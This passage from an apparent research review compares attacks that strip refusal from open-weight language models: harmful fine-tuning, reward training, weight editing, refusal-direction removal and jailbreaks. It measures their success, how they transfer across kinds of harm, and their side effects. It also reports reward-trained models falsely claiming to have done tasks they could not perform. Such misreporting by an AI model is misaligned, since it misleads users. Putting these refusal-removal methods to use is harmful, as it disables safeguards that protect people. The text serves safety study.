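Some attacks supply only part of an answer. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning with model editing, a family of methods developed to correct individual facts stored in a model's weights. Their edit replaced the opening words of the model's reply to a harmful request with the opening words of a harmful answer. This differs from editing out the refusal direction because the attacker specifies some of the text the model should produce.

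They also tested an attack that trains the model without example answers. It adjusts the weights until the model's internal vectors for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, and penalises changes to the vectors for harmless requests. Its aim is similar to that of the optimised edits used to remove refusal, but it uses ordinary fine-tuning.

The table gives the percentage of 50 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, averaged over three runs.

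| Model | Before attack | Fine-tuning on harmful answers | Training without answers | Editing opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 2.0 | 89.3 | 82.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.0 | 86.0 | 68.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 30.0 | 80.0 | 69.3 | 74.0 |

Fine-tuning on full answers succeeded most often on all three models. But training without answers came within 7 points of that on Llama-2-13B, and it beat editing on both Llama models even though editing supplies some harmful text. The amount of harmful text supplied therefore doesn't explain the ranking. The small gap on Llama-2-13B suggests that most of the increase came from removing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, rather than from the harmful answers.

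Editing was also the least dependable attack. In the same study, it worked on the smaller Llama-2-7B but failed to make two other models, Beaver and Mistral, much more harmful, and it often reduced their general ability. These editing methods target the places where a model stores particular associations, and a general tendency to refuse may not be stored that way. It may also have been harder to show an effect on Beaver and Mistral, which complied with 40% and 64% of the requests before any attack.

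### Transfer from one kind of harm to others

An attacker can train on only a small sample of harmful requests, but Kabir and Tiganj found that compliance learned on one kind of request mostly spread to others. They used rewards to train separate copies of their Qwen and Llama models, each on one of six categories of request, such as deception, privacy or violence, and then tested the copies on 16 categories. Harmfulness averaged about 4.6 out of 5 across all the categories and was only slightly higher on the category used for training. The main exception was the models trained on privacy requests, where compliance spread less.

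Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, went further and trained with a single, comparatively mild request that did not explicitly ask for violence, illegal activity or sexual content. Attack success for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rose from 13% to 93% on a benchmark with 44 categories of harm. The paper reports similar patterns in the other models it tested, which came from six families and had 7 to 20 billion parameters.

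They also compared these models with versions other people had published that were edited to remove refusal. For GPT-OSS-20B, the edited version scored 70% on the 44-category benchmark and 18% on another, compared with 93% and 46% for the version trained on one request. On the remaining three benchmarks, the edited version scored slightly higher, at 96% to 98% compared with 91% to 96%. One published edit is limited evidence about refusal removal in general, especially because Young found large differences between editing methods.

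Compliance learned through supervised fine-tuning spreads across topics in the same way. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers about one topic and tested them on the others. On Llama-2-7B, attack success on the untrained topics rose by 53 to 68 percentage points, depending on the training topic. It rose by 25 to 39 points on Beaver and 21 to 30 on Mistral. Training on a variety of topics usually worked better than training on one, so the spread was incomplete.

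One explanation is that refusals of very different requests have much in common, including their opening words, so weakening refusal of one request weakens it for others. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that their method suppresses shared safety behaviour. But the same results would appear if training left the old refusal signal in place and added a general tendency to comply strong enough to outweigh it. A test of transfer measures only the outcome, so telling the two explanations apart requires looking inside the model.

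### Three stages of refusal

*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, compared two forms of supervised fine-tuning. It divided refusal into three stages, in which the model recognises that a request is harmful, begins its reply with words of refusal, and completes the refusal without adding anything unsafe. The researchers traced the first two stages in Llama-2-7B-chat by copying internal vectors from its processing of a harmful request into its processing of a similar harmless one, and checking whether the model then leaned towards refusing. Information about the harmful words had moved to the end of the prompt by about the 14th layer, and later layers turned it into a signal to refuse.

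Leong and colleagues then fine-tuned one version of the model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and another on examples in which the model adopted the identity of an assistant that obeys every instruction. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from close to 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale. They chose versions with similar scores so that they could compare how the attacks worked.

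Training on harmful answers weakened the harm signal in the upper layers, which disrupted the first stage. Training the model to adopt an obedient identity left that stage largely intact.

Training on harmful answers also suppressed some opening words more strongly than training in an obedient identity did. It lowered the logit of "Sorry" by 10.3, compared with 5.1 for the obedient identity. Because a word's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, "Sorry" became about 30,000 times less likely relative to an unaffected word after the first attack, and about 160 times less likely after the second. Across the words that each attack suppressed, the average fall was 7.0 for harmful answers and 3.9 for the obedient identity. The logits of compliant openings such as "Here" and "To" rose by more similar amounts, averaging 4.1 and 3.9.

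Both attacks made compliant openings more likely, mainly through the last layer and the attention components of the upper layers. Training on harmful answers also suppressed refusal words in roughly layers 18 to 23, where it also disrupted the harm signal. In this model, training in an obedient identity mostly overrode a refusal signal that was still there, while training on harmful answers both weakened the signal and overrode it. Two attacks that use the same training objective and look the same in the model's outputs can therefore differ in whether they leave the original signal intact.

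To test the third stage, Leong and colleagues started the model's reply with part of a refusal and let the model continue. An intact model should finish the refusal. Given the first 50 tokens of a refusal, the attacked models still produced unsafe replies about half as often as they did without one. The model with the obedient identity did worse at this stage, although its harm signal was better preserved. A system prompt that encouraged safe behaviour helped only a little.

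These findings come from one model with seven billion parameters and very small sets of training examples. The layer numbers are specific to that model, and larger or newer models may distribute the same functions across their layers differently. The study also did not include reward training.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusal

Supervised fine-tuning can weaken refusal even if its examples contain nothing harmful. Developers often fine-tune an open-weight model on ordinary material to make it better at a particular task, and nearly all the answers in that material begin by helping. Minimizing cross-entropy makes those openings more likely. The objective includes nothing to preserve refusals of harmful requests, and the model uses the same weights for ordinary and harmful requests. In the two-outcome example, if training raised the compliant logit by 2 for every request, the probability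 of complying with the harmful one would rise from 0.018 to 0.12.

Gong and colleagues saw changes of about this size when they trained three models to solve mathematics problems, using two fine-tuning methods on each. Attack success rose in five of the six cases. On Llama-2-7B it rose from 2% to 10% with both methods. On Mistral it rose by 26 points with one method and 16 with the other, and on Beaver it rose by 8 points with one and fell by 2 with the other. The test had 50 requests, so a change of 8 points is only four requests, and the smaller changes could easily be noise.

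Gong and colleagues tried to repair the damage by fine-tuning the mathematics models again, this time on requests paired with safe answers. This lowered attack success on Mistral, but on Llama-2-7B attack success rose from 10% to about 61%, and the model lost much of its mathematical ability. The researchers think the second fine-tuning undermined Llama's earlier safety training. One possible reason is that many of the safe answers may have responded to sensitive requests with harmless information instead of a refusal, which would again have taught the model to begin by helping.

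In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama-3 model on harmless or harmful answers. Two kinds of training on harmless answers greatly reduced refusal but hardly changed how often harmful content followed once the model had refused or complied. Training on harmful answers also made such content common after a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning is compliance training in its method, because it teaches the model to imitate answers. But its effect in this experiment was closer to that of refusal removal, since the model refused less and otherwise responded much as before.

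The resemblance may not hold for every model. The Llama-3 model still completed its refusals almost every time after one of the two kinds of harmless training, which taught it an obedient identity. In Leong and colleagues' experiment, similar training left Llama-2 largely unable to complete its refusals. The studies used different models and different examples, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

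## Effects on general ability, coherence and character

The weights that an attacker changes to stop a model's refusals also affect its other behavior, so an attack can damage the model's reasoning, coherence or general manner. Kabir and Tiganj provide the most direct comparison of this damage, using three attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Three attacks on the same two models

Both kinds of training used the same small set of harmful requests. In reward training, the judge gave higher scores to answers that violated a written safety policy more seriously. To remove refusal, Kabir and Tiganj took the mean-difference direction from a single middle or late layer and edited only selected matrices.

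GPT-4o-mini then rated the altered models' replies to two sets of harmful requests from 1 to 5, and all six models scored close to the maximum. On one of the sets, both reward-trained models averaged 5.0, while the fine-tuned Qwen averaged 4.8 and the fine-tuned Llama 4.9. The comparison depends on these scores being similar, because an attack that left a model only partly compliant might preserve its abilities by changing it less. The evidence is slightly weaker for refusal removal, because the researchers also used one of the two test sets to estimate the direction.

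The table gives the models' scores on five standard benchmarks, where higher is better. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests short programming tasks, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids popular misconceptions when answering questions.

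| Model | Version | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 |
| | Refusal removal | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 65.3 | 60.2 |
| | Reward training | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 | 57.4 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 71.7 | 55.0 |
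| | Refusal removal | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 72.0 | 50.8 |
| | Reward training | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 | 65.4 | 45.0 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 49.5 | 41.4 |

Refusal removal changed every score except TruthfulQA by less than 2 points. Reward training left mathematics, programming and instruction following almost intact in both models. It lowered Llama's scores by 6.3 points on HellaSwag and 10.0 on TruthfulQA, but raised Qwen's HellaSwag score by 6.0.

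Supervised fine-tuning did by far the most damage, and it damaged the two models differently. The fine-tuned Qwen could still solve about three quarters of the mathematics problems, but it followed only a quarter of the IFEval instructions, possibly because it had learned to write in the style of the training answers whatever the instruction. The fine-tuned Llama lost nearly all its ability on tasks that require a long, exact answer. Its score of zero on HumanEval suggests that it had stopped writing usable code. But a change of format can't explain the whole loss, because the GSM8K scoring accepted answers in a flexible format, and Llama's score on an easy multiple-choice science test also fell, from 73.9 to 42.4.

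### Why the collapse may not be typical of fine-tuning

Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that the greater damage the table shows from supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers may partly reflect how they ran the training. They did not fully match the two kinds of training, and they trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary from run to run. Both models are also small, and the language model that supplied the rewards may have made systematic errors.

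Their results over the course of training do suggest that the methods differ. The reward-trained models kept their abilities as training continued, while the fine-tuned models became less capable as they became more compliant. One explanation is that supervised fine-tuning is easier to overdo, because it keeps changing the model until the model has all but memorised the given answers, whereas reward training stops changing it once all the answers in a group comply equally well.

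Arditi and colleagues show that collapse is avoidable. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a close predecessor of the model in the table, on harmful answers written by another chat model. Counting refusal phrases, they found that the fine-tuned model refused 0% of harmful requests, compared with 1% when they deleted the refusal direction instead. A judge labelled 92% of the fine-tuned model's replies unsafe, and 85% of the replies after deletion.

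To check for wider damage, Arditi and colleagues measured each model's average cross-entropy per token. On ordinary web text it was 2.348 for the original model, 2.362 after deletion and 2.382 after fine-tuning. On the original model's own replies to harmless requests, it was 0.195, 0.213 and 0.273. Compared with the original, the probability given to each token in those replies was on average about 1.8% lower after deletion and 7.5% lower after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore changed the model more than deletion did, but not on the scale of a fall in GSM8K score from 76.9 to 2.4. However, they did not report GSM8K for the fine-tuned model, and an average over ordinary text could hide a loss in mathematics. They also cite earlier attacks in which fine-tuning undid safety training with little loss of general ability.

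The same experiment also blocked refusal in another way, which disturbed harmless behaviour more than fine-tuning on harmful answers did, even though it used no such answers. The researchers subtracted the whole difference between the harmful and harmless means from every vector at one layer, instead of deleting the component along the refusal direction. In the earlier toy example, this moves the harmful mean from (4, 5, 2) to (1, 1, 2), where the harmless mean used to be. But it also moves the harmless mean to (−2, −3, 2), and its component along r falls from 1.4 to −3.6, far outside the usual range. Cross-entropy on the original model's replies to harmless requests rose to 0.441.

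### The cost of refusal removal

Across their 13 models, Arditi and colleagues found that deleting the refusal direction lowered scores on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA by less than 1% on average. In most cases they could not distinguish the change from noise. The clearest exception was an early seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose GSM8K score fell from 48.1 to 41.8.

Later work found larger losses with some tools. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared three refusal-removal tools on three models of seven to nine billion parameters. The best and worst results on GSM8K both came from Yi-1.5-9B. A simple tool that makes a single pass through the model raised the model's score from 70.9 to 72.4, which is within the margin of error. A tool that searches automatically for a good edit lowered the score by 18.8 points, to 52.1. The search tool also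 lowered a DeepSeek model's score by 4.5 points and a Mistral model's by 0.2.

Young suggests that mathematical reasoning and refusal may share some of the same internal mechanisms. If so, it is odd that the two simple tools changed Yi's GSM8K score by no more than 1.5 points. The simple tools may have removed less refusal, but the study reports remaining refusals only for the search tool, which left Yi refusing 25 of 100 harmful requests. The study also ran each edit only once. The results show that a badly chosen edit can seriously harm a model's mathematics, but not that removing refusal necessarily causes such harm.

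Young's later, larger comparison of older and newer releases tested 42 edited models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming. The change in a model's average score ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, and differences of one or two points on a single benchmark are within the noise. An average can hide a larger loss in one skill. For instance, the optimised edit of OLMo-2-32B lowered the model's score on one of the two programming benchmarks by 13.2 points.

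Removing refusal more thoroughly did not necessarily reduce ability more. Four edited models that other people had published refused less than Young's best versions, and their average scores stayed within 1 point of the original model's.

### Why a small change in the first word proves little

Tools that search for an edit need a quick way to estimate side effects, since running every benchmark on every candidate would take too long. A common choice is to compare the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to harmless requests before and after the edit. The measure is the KL divergence,

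D = Σᵢ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

where P(i) is the original model's probability for token i and Q(i) is the edited model's. If D is close to zero, the two models would begin their replies in nearly the same way.

A reply has many tokens, and the first is often the least informative. The solution to a mathematics problem may begin with "To" or "Let" whether or not the model is about to get the arithmetic right. Small errors also accumulate. Suppose that an edit adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token. The first token would look almost unchanged, but the chance of avoiding any such mistake over a 200-token solution would be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so nearly a fifth of the solutions that used to be right would now be wrong.

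In Young's results, the edit that corrects for rescaled updates lowered Gemma-4-31B's score by 53.0 points on HumanEval and by 21.4 points on average across the five benchmarks, even though the edit stayed within the study's limit on first-token change. The same correction lowered OLMo-2-32B's average by 8.1 points.

Across 56 edited models, first-token change had almost no correlation with change in ability (−0.03), but models that drifted further over whole replies tended to lose more ability (a correlation of −0.48). Young measured this drift by taking the original model's replies to 350 harmless prompts and calculating how much less probable each token became after the edit, averaging log p(original) − log p(edited) over all the tokens.

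The correlation is near zero partly because Young selected edits with a small first-token change, and a measure that hardly varies can't predict much. But the earlier tool comparison, which allowed larger changes, fits the same pattern. With the search tool, first-token divergence was 0.317 for the Mistral model, which lost 0.2 points on GSM8K, and 0.248 for Yi, which lost 18.8. Three models are too few to estimate a relationship, but they show that a model with a smaller first-token change can lose more.

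### Why truthfulness scores fall

Removing refusal generally does little damage, except on TruthfulQA. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, TruthfulQA scores fell for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and an average of 3.2. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3-8B rejected the premise and said there was no evidence for it. The edited model also said there was no definitive proof, but then suggested why governments might hide the truth, such as to avoid panic.

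In this example, the edited model goes along with the question more readily, with no obvious loss of knowledge about UFOs. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. Correcting a false premise and refusing a harmful request both require the model to resist what the user asks for, so an edit that weakens one may weaken the other.

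Refusal removal slightly lowered translation quality in a study of a legitimate use. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to translate and summarise rulings, some of which describe sexual and violent crimes in detail. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, found that Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.8% of such tasks. After refusal removal it refused none, and the share of replies with an added warning fell from 7.9% to 5.1%. Three language models acting as judges scored its translations 0.01 to 0.09 points lower than before on a five-point scale.

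The edited model stayed within 1 point of the original on general benchmarks of knowledge, everyday reasoning and instruction following, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 71.5 to 64.4. It also helped with many more harmful requests, with attack success on HarmBench rising from 14.5% to 55.5%. The loss of truthfulness may matter little to the court in translation, where the source text determines the content. It would matter more if staff asked the model factual questions.

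Compliance training also lowers TruthfulQA scores. In Kabir and Tiganj's experiment, reward training lowered Llama's score by 10.0 points without reducing its mathematics score, while refusal removal lowered it by 4.2. On Qwen the two attacks had similar effects, with drops of 2.9 and 2.7 points. A greater tendency to accept what a question assumes fits this pattern better than a loss of factual knowledge, which would probably have lowered other scores too, but none of these studies tested that explanation directly. It explains less about the fine-tuned models, whose scores fell by 17.0 points on Qwen and 13.6 on Llama, because they also did worse on most other tests.

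### Changes in decisions that involve no refusal

Benchmarks of ability can miss changes in how a model makes judgements when there is no right answer to know. Fafuła (2026) looked for such a change in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, using a task unrelated to harm. Models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted each week whether a stock's price would rise or fall. Fafuła tested a Gemma model, a Qwen model and a version of each with refusal removed, and gave all four the same analysts' reports. Each model made five predictions per week for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models.

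The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove. The edited models were still more optimistic, predicting a rise more often than the originals by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). A rising market can't explain the gap, because both versions of each model received the same evidence and the edited versions were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell. This is the strongest result in the study because Fafuła specified the test before collecting the data.

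Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in the edited Qwen and fell by 0.008 in the edited Gemma. Both edited models used fewer words of doubt when the prompt required them to criticise their own decision. In Qwen, such words fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per 100 words. However, Fafuła fixed the list of doubt words only after the models had run, and the results did not support a prediction made in advance about very low confidence. The edited models changed their answers between repeated predictions no more than the originals did, so the editing affected how much doubt they expressed rather than how consistently they chose.

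Loss of ability is unlikely to explain the edited models' more optimistic judgements. All four models always produced output in the required format, and the two Qwen models performed almost identically on the study's other checks of instruction following. The edited models also did not predict the market any better than the originals. An edited model used as an adviser could therefore give systematically more optimistic judgements while passing every test of competence.

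It is less certain that removing refusal itself caused the change. Both edited models came from the same publisher, whose procedure is not fully public. Fafuła also did not test whether an edit of similar size along an unrelated direction would shift the predictions too. The decisions all involved one task in Polish, and the optimism may be a more general positivity unrelated to finance.

Arditi and colleagues had seen no such change in a small sample of harmless requests. The edited Llama-3-8B gave almost the same answers as the original, often word for word. But the researchers always took the model's most probable next token, which can conceal a moderate shift in its probabilities. If a model's chance of predicting a rise goes from 60% to 72%, its most probable answer stays the same. Detecting the difference takes many repeated samples, as in Fafuła's study.

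### Whether compliance training changes character more widely

Kabir and Tiganj gave the models personality questionnaires to see whether the attacks changed more than ability. These included the Big Five inventory and a short test of the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the average scores most in both models. Reward training changed Qwen's scores only slightly on the standard personality traits but more on the dark-triad questions, and it also shifted Llama's dark-triad scores more noticeably. Refusal removal had moderate effects that varied between the models.

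These scores are weak evidence of anything like a human personality, and Kabir and Tiganj treat them only as descriptions of how the models answer standard questions. They took the questionnaires from research by Tosato and colleagues on how unstable such scores are in language models. The fine-tuned models' scores are especially hard to interpret. A model that follows only a quarter of simple instructions may give unusual answers because it has trouble answering questions, rather than because its outlook has become darker.

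Tests of moral and social judgement have the same problem. In one test, the model decides whether a character trait fits a described action. The original Llama scored 87.0, compared with 87.4 after refusal removal, 70.2 after reward training and 35.2 after supervised fine-tuning. Random yes-or-no answers would be right about half the time, so the score of 35.2 suggests a bias towards one answer more than a different view of virtue. Qwen scored 92.2 both before and after reward training, which suggests that rewarding harmful answers does not always corrupt moral judgement.

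Refusal removal substantially lowered Qwen's score on one of these tests, ToxiGen, which measures how well a model recognises hateful statements. The score fell from 83.4 to 68.4 after refusal removal, but only to 82.9 after reward training. Llama's score fell more after reward training, from 84.9 to 76.0, than after refusal removal, which lowered it to 83.0. If a model's refusal direction also carries information about harm, deleting it could impair this kind of judgement, and the size of the effect may depend on the model.

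Earlier work found a more alarming case of narrow training causing broad changes. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to prompts unrelated to code. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational.

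The educational version is most relevant to compliance training. It also taught the models to write insecure code, so the flaws alone can't have caused the wider change. One interpretation is that the models learned what sort of assistant would give such an answer. An assistant acts against its user when it slips a security flaw into a program, but does what the user wants when it supplies flawed code for a lesson.

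Compliance training resembles the lesson in that the user openly asks for something harmful and the assistant provides it. On this interpretation, it should make a model obedient rather than hostile, and the main effect should be compliance with other requests. The spread of compliance from one kind of harm to others fits that prediction, as does the tendency of Kabir and Tiganj's reward-trained models to claim that they had carried out tasks they had no means of performing. But the prediction relies on an analogy between two kinds of training, and harmful answers may teach more than obedience. If the answers used in supervised fine-tuning are also contemptuous or cruel, the model learns to imitate that too, whereas rewarding compliance alone encourages this less.

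## Whether the harmful answers are competent

A model that has stopped refusing may still give poor answers. The measured rate depends on the judge. In Young's comparison of releases, the 32 edited versions of the larger models refused 32.3% of harmful requests. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, labelled 75.1% of the other responses harmful, and another, WildGuard, labelled 55.8% harmful. Responses that were neither refusals nor harmful therefore made up 16.8% of all responses by HarmBench's labels and about 30% by WildGuard's.

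### Answers that neither refuse nor help

A response can fall into this gap because it is evasive, wrong, or unreadable. For example, a model asked how to forge a document may describe the history of forgery, give a method that could not work, or produce empty or garbled text. Young rarely found empty or garbled text, but did not count evasions and errors separately. The judges only read the responses, so a detailed answer with a fatal mistake can still count as harmful. The 16.8% figure therefore probably leaves out many errors.

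The two judges' labels differed even more for the original models. When those models did not refuse, the HarmBench classifier labelled 79.0% of their responses harmful and WildGuard 29.6%. Removing refusal therefore slightly lowered the harmful share of non-refusing responses according to HarmBench, but nearly doubled it according to WildGuard. The comparison is also uneven because the original models answered only about a fifth of the requests, presumably the milder ones. The share of all requests that received a harmful answer is easier to interpret, and by the HarmBench classifier it was 16.0% for the original models and 51.0% for the edited ones.

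The share of responses that neither refused nor gave a harmful answer varied widely between edits. After plain mean-difference removal, OLMo-2-32B refused 33.5% of requests and gave harmful answers to 32.0%, leaving about a third in which it did neither. After the edit that also protects harmless behaviour, it refused 3.6% and gave harmful answers to 83.5%, leaving about 13%.

A gap this large can reverse a comparison between models. With that second edit, Gemma-4-31B gave fewer harmful answers than the older Gemma-2-27B (31.6% against 45.5%), even though it also refused less often (40.4% against 45.2%). Counting only refusals would therefore wrongly rank the newer model as the more dangerous one.

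Developers can also create such a gap on purpose. Young cites a defence that lets an attacker remove the refusals but makes most of the model's answers to hazardous requests false.

### Valid answers after three attacks

Kabir and Tiganj checked whether their altered models' harmful answers were valid. They combined prompts from HarmBench with prompts from BabyBLUE, a benchmark designed to tell harmful answers from hallucinations, which are plausible but invented. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model complied with, the percentage that received a compliant and valid answer, and the share of compliant answers that were valid.

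| Model | Version | Complied | Complied and valid | Valid share of compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 23.6 | 19.8 | 84.0 |
| | Refusal removal | 68.7 | 53.8 | 78.3 |
| | Reward training | 74.4 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 67.3 | 54.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 23.3 | 21.8 | 93.3 |
| | Refusal removal | 77.6 | 60.0 | 77.4 |
| | Reward training | 80.7 | 66.4 | 82.4 |
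| | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.0 | 30.9 | 67.1 |

On Qwen, the three attacks produced almost the same share of valid harmful answers, and the differences could be chance because Kabir and Tiganj trained each model only once. On Llama, supervised fine-tuning produced about half as many as the other attacks, mostly because the fine-tuned model complied less often and partly because its compliant answers were less often valid. Yet the same model averaged 4.9 out of 5 when GPT-4o-mini rated its harmfulness on another set of prompts. The two tests used different prompts and scoring, but a harmfulness score near the maximum does not guarantee that a model's harmful answers are valid.

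The original models had the highest share of valid answers among their compliant answers. But they complied with fewer than a quarter of the prompts, and those may have been the easier ones, so the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that the attacks made the models less competent. Comparing the increases in compliance and valid compliance is more informative. On Llama, refusal removal raised compliance by 54.3 percentage points and valid compliance by 38.2, so about 70% of the added compliance was valid. Supervised fine-tuning raised them by 22.7 and 9.1 points, so 40% of the added compliance was valid.

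The validity test seems fairly easy to pass. The fine-tuned Llama had lost nearly all its ability in school mathematics, but two thirds of its compliant answers still passed. One possible reason is that some harmful requests, such as those for misinformation, need fluent text more than exact reasoning. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the model could guide someone through a long technical procedure.

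### Claims to know or do the impossible

Kabir and Tiganj also gave the models harmless requests that no model could fulfil. The reward-trained models wrote that they had completed actions they could not perform. A text-only model might, for instance, write that it had delivered a parcel.

To measure this tendency, the researchers used questions from the HalluLens benchmark about things that don't exist. The model should say it has no information about them, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of questions for which it makes something up instead. The table gives these rates as percentages. Its last column shows the reward-trained models after a further round of training meant to correct the problem.

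| Model | Original | Refusal removal | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward training | Reward training, then correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 | 75.5 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 12.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 2.0 |

After either kind of compliance training, the models accepted nearly every false question. The training methods may explain this. A judge that rewards harmful compliance gives "I can't do that" a low score, whether the model is refusing or admitting a real limit, so reward training makes both rarer. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers nearly always supply what the user asked for, so the model sees almost no examples of admitting a limit. The two kinds of model failed somewhat differently, though. Kabir and Tiganj describe the fine-tuned models' responses as often confused, which fits those models' wider loss of ability.

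Refusal removal does not teach the model this, and it slightly lowered Llama's rate. This fits what Joad and colleagues found, which is that refusals for lack of information have their own direction in the residual stream. An edit aimed at refusals of harmful requests could leave that direction unchanged. But Qwen's rate rose by 14.7 points. The two directions may overlap more in Qwen, but Kabir and Tiganj did not test this.

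The correction was to reward the reward-trained models for acknowledging that they could not complete a request. Qwen's rate then fell part of the way back to its original level, and Llama's fell below its original level. A model that denied knowing about anything would also score well on this test, but the corrected Llama still complied with 75.6% of the harmful prompts, compared with 80.7% before the correction, so it had not simply learned to decline. Qwen's compliance with harmful prompts hardly changed, from 74.4% to 73.6%.

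The models had learned to admit when they lacked a tool or had never heard of a name, but this neither restored their refusals nor made them better at harmful tasks. The valid share of compliant answers fell slightly, from 75.5% to 74.0% on Qwen and from 82.4% to 80.6% on Llama, although one might expect a model that makes less up to give more reliable harmful answers.

### Willingness and skill in security tasks

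Code is easier to check than most harmful answers, because software can test whether it is well formed and whether it runs. *Willing but Unable* (2026) removed refusal from three sizes of a coding model and cut their refusal rates to zero or nearly zero. Before the removal, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, produced valid code for none of the requests. Afterward, it produced valid code for 95% of the requests in one dataset and 96.7% in the other.

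According to the paper, this large increase reflects greater compliance, not greater skill, because the original model refused every request and so produced no code to check. Code can also be valid without doing what the user asked for. In Young's summary of the paper, the edited models complied with requests to insert security flaws, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, separated willingness from skill more directly. They tested three small Qwen models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) on 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. They also gave each model ten requests for misuse and counted a response as unsafe if it did not refuse and described a procedure. In one condition, they deleted a single refusal direction while the model ran. In another, they fine-tuned the model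 on answers to legitimate security tasks, which taught it to do such tasks without showing it any harmful answers.

| Condition | Security tasks refused | Security task score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Prompt stating that the work is authorised | 11% | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Random direction deleted | 11% | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction deleted | 11% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
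| Four refusal directions deleted | 9% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning on security tasks | 0% | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Deleting the refusal direction made the models much more willing to help with misuse but barely raised their scores on security tasks. Even that small gain is doubtful, because deleting a random direction reduced refusals of security tasks by just as much, and in an earlier trial on fewer prompts, deleting the refusal direction lowered the scores of all three Qwen models.

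Removing refusals could not have raised the average score much. The original models refused 17% of the tasks and averaged 0.46 overall. If those refusals scored zero, the average on the remaining 83% was 0.46 / 0.83, or about 0.55. A model that never refused and did equally well on the previously refused tasks would therefore score about 0.55. Fine-tuning reached 0.87, and the gain above 0.55 has to come from doing the tasks better.

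Some of that improvement may be in the form of the answers, because the score came from fixed rules and a model can learn from its training examples what kind of answer satisfies such rules. The researchers checked four repair tasks by running the code. The original model passed one, and the fine-tuned model passed two.

The unsafe-compliance figures also come from few responses. Each condition had 30 responses, ten from each of three models, so the rise from 0.10 to 0.47 means 14 responses instead of 3, and the difference between 0.10 and 0.13 is one response. The large difference appeared again when David and Gervais repeated the test on one model with three random seeds. Unsafe compliance was 0.53 with the refusal direction deleted and 0.07 after fine-tuning on security tasks.

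Deleting four directions did not increase unsafe compliance, so the harm from this kind of edit depends a good deal on which directions the attacker deletes. Fine-tuning results also varied. When David and Gervais fine-tuned on a mix of security examples meant to suppress refusal and ordinary harmless examples, the task score was 0.84 but unsafe compliance was 0.27. Training on the harmless examples alone gave an unsafe compliance of 0.30, another case of harmless fine-tuning weakening refusal.

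The study used fine-tuning to teach legitimate work, so it does not show how much skill an attacker could add by training on harmful answers. Its results are consistent with the expectation that supervised fine-tuning can add skill, while deleting a direction only gives access to skill the model already has.

### How attacks through the prompt compare

An attacker who can't change a model's weights can try a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past its refusals. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy such attacks cost. Checking whether instructions for a weapon are correct takes expert knowledge, so the researchers made models refuse questions with known answers instead, mostly in mathematics and biology. They then attacked the models and marked the answers. If b is the original model's accuracy and a is the attacked model's accuracy on the questions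 it answers, the jailbreak tax is

T = (b − a) / b

Questions that the model still refuses do not count towards a, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers.

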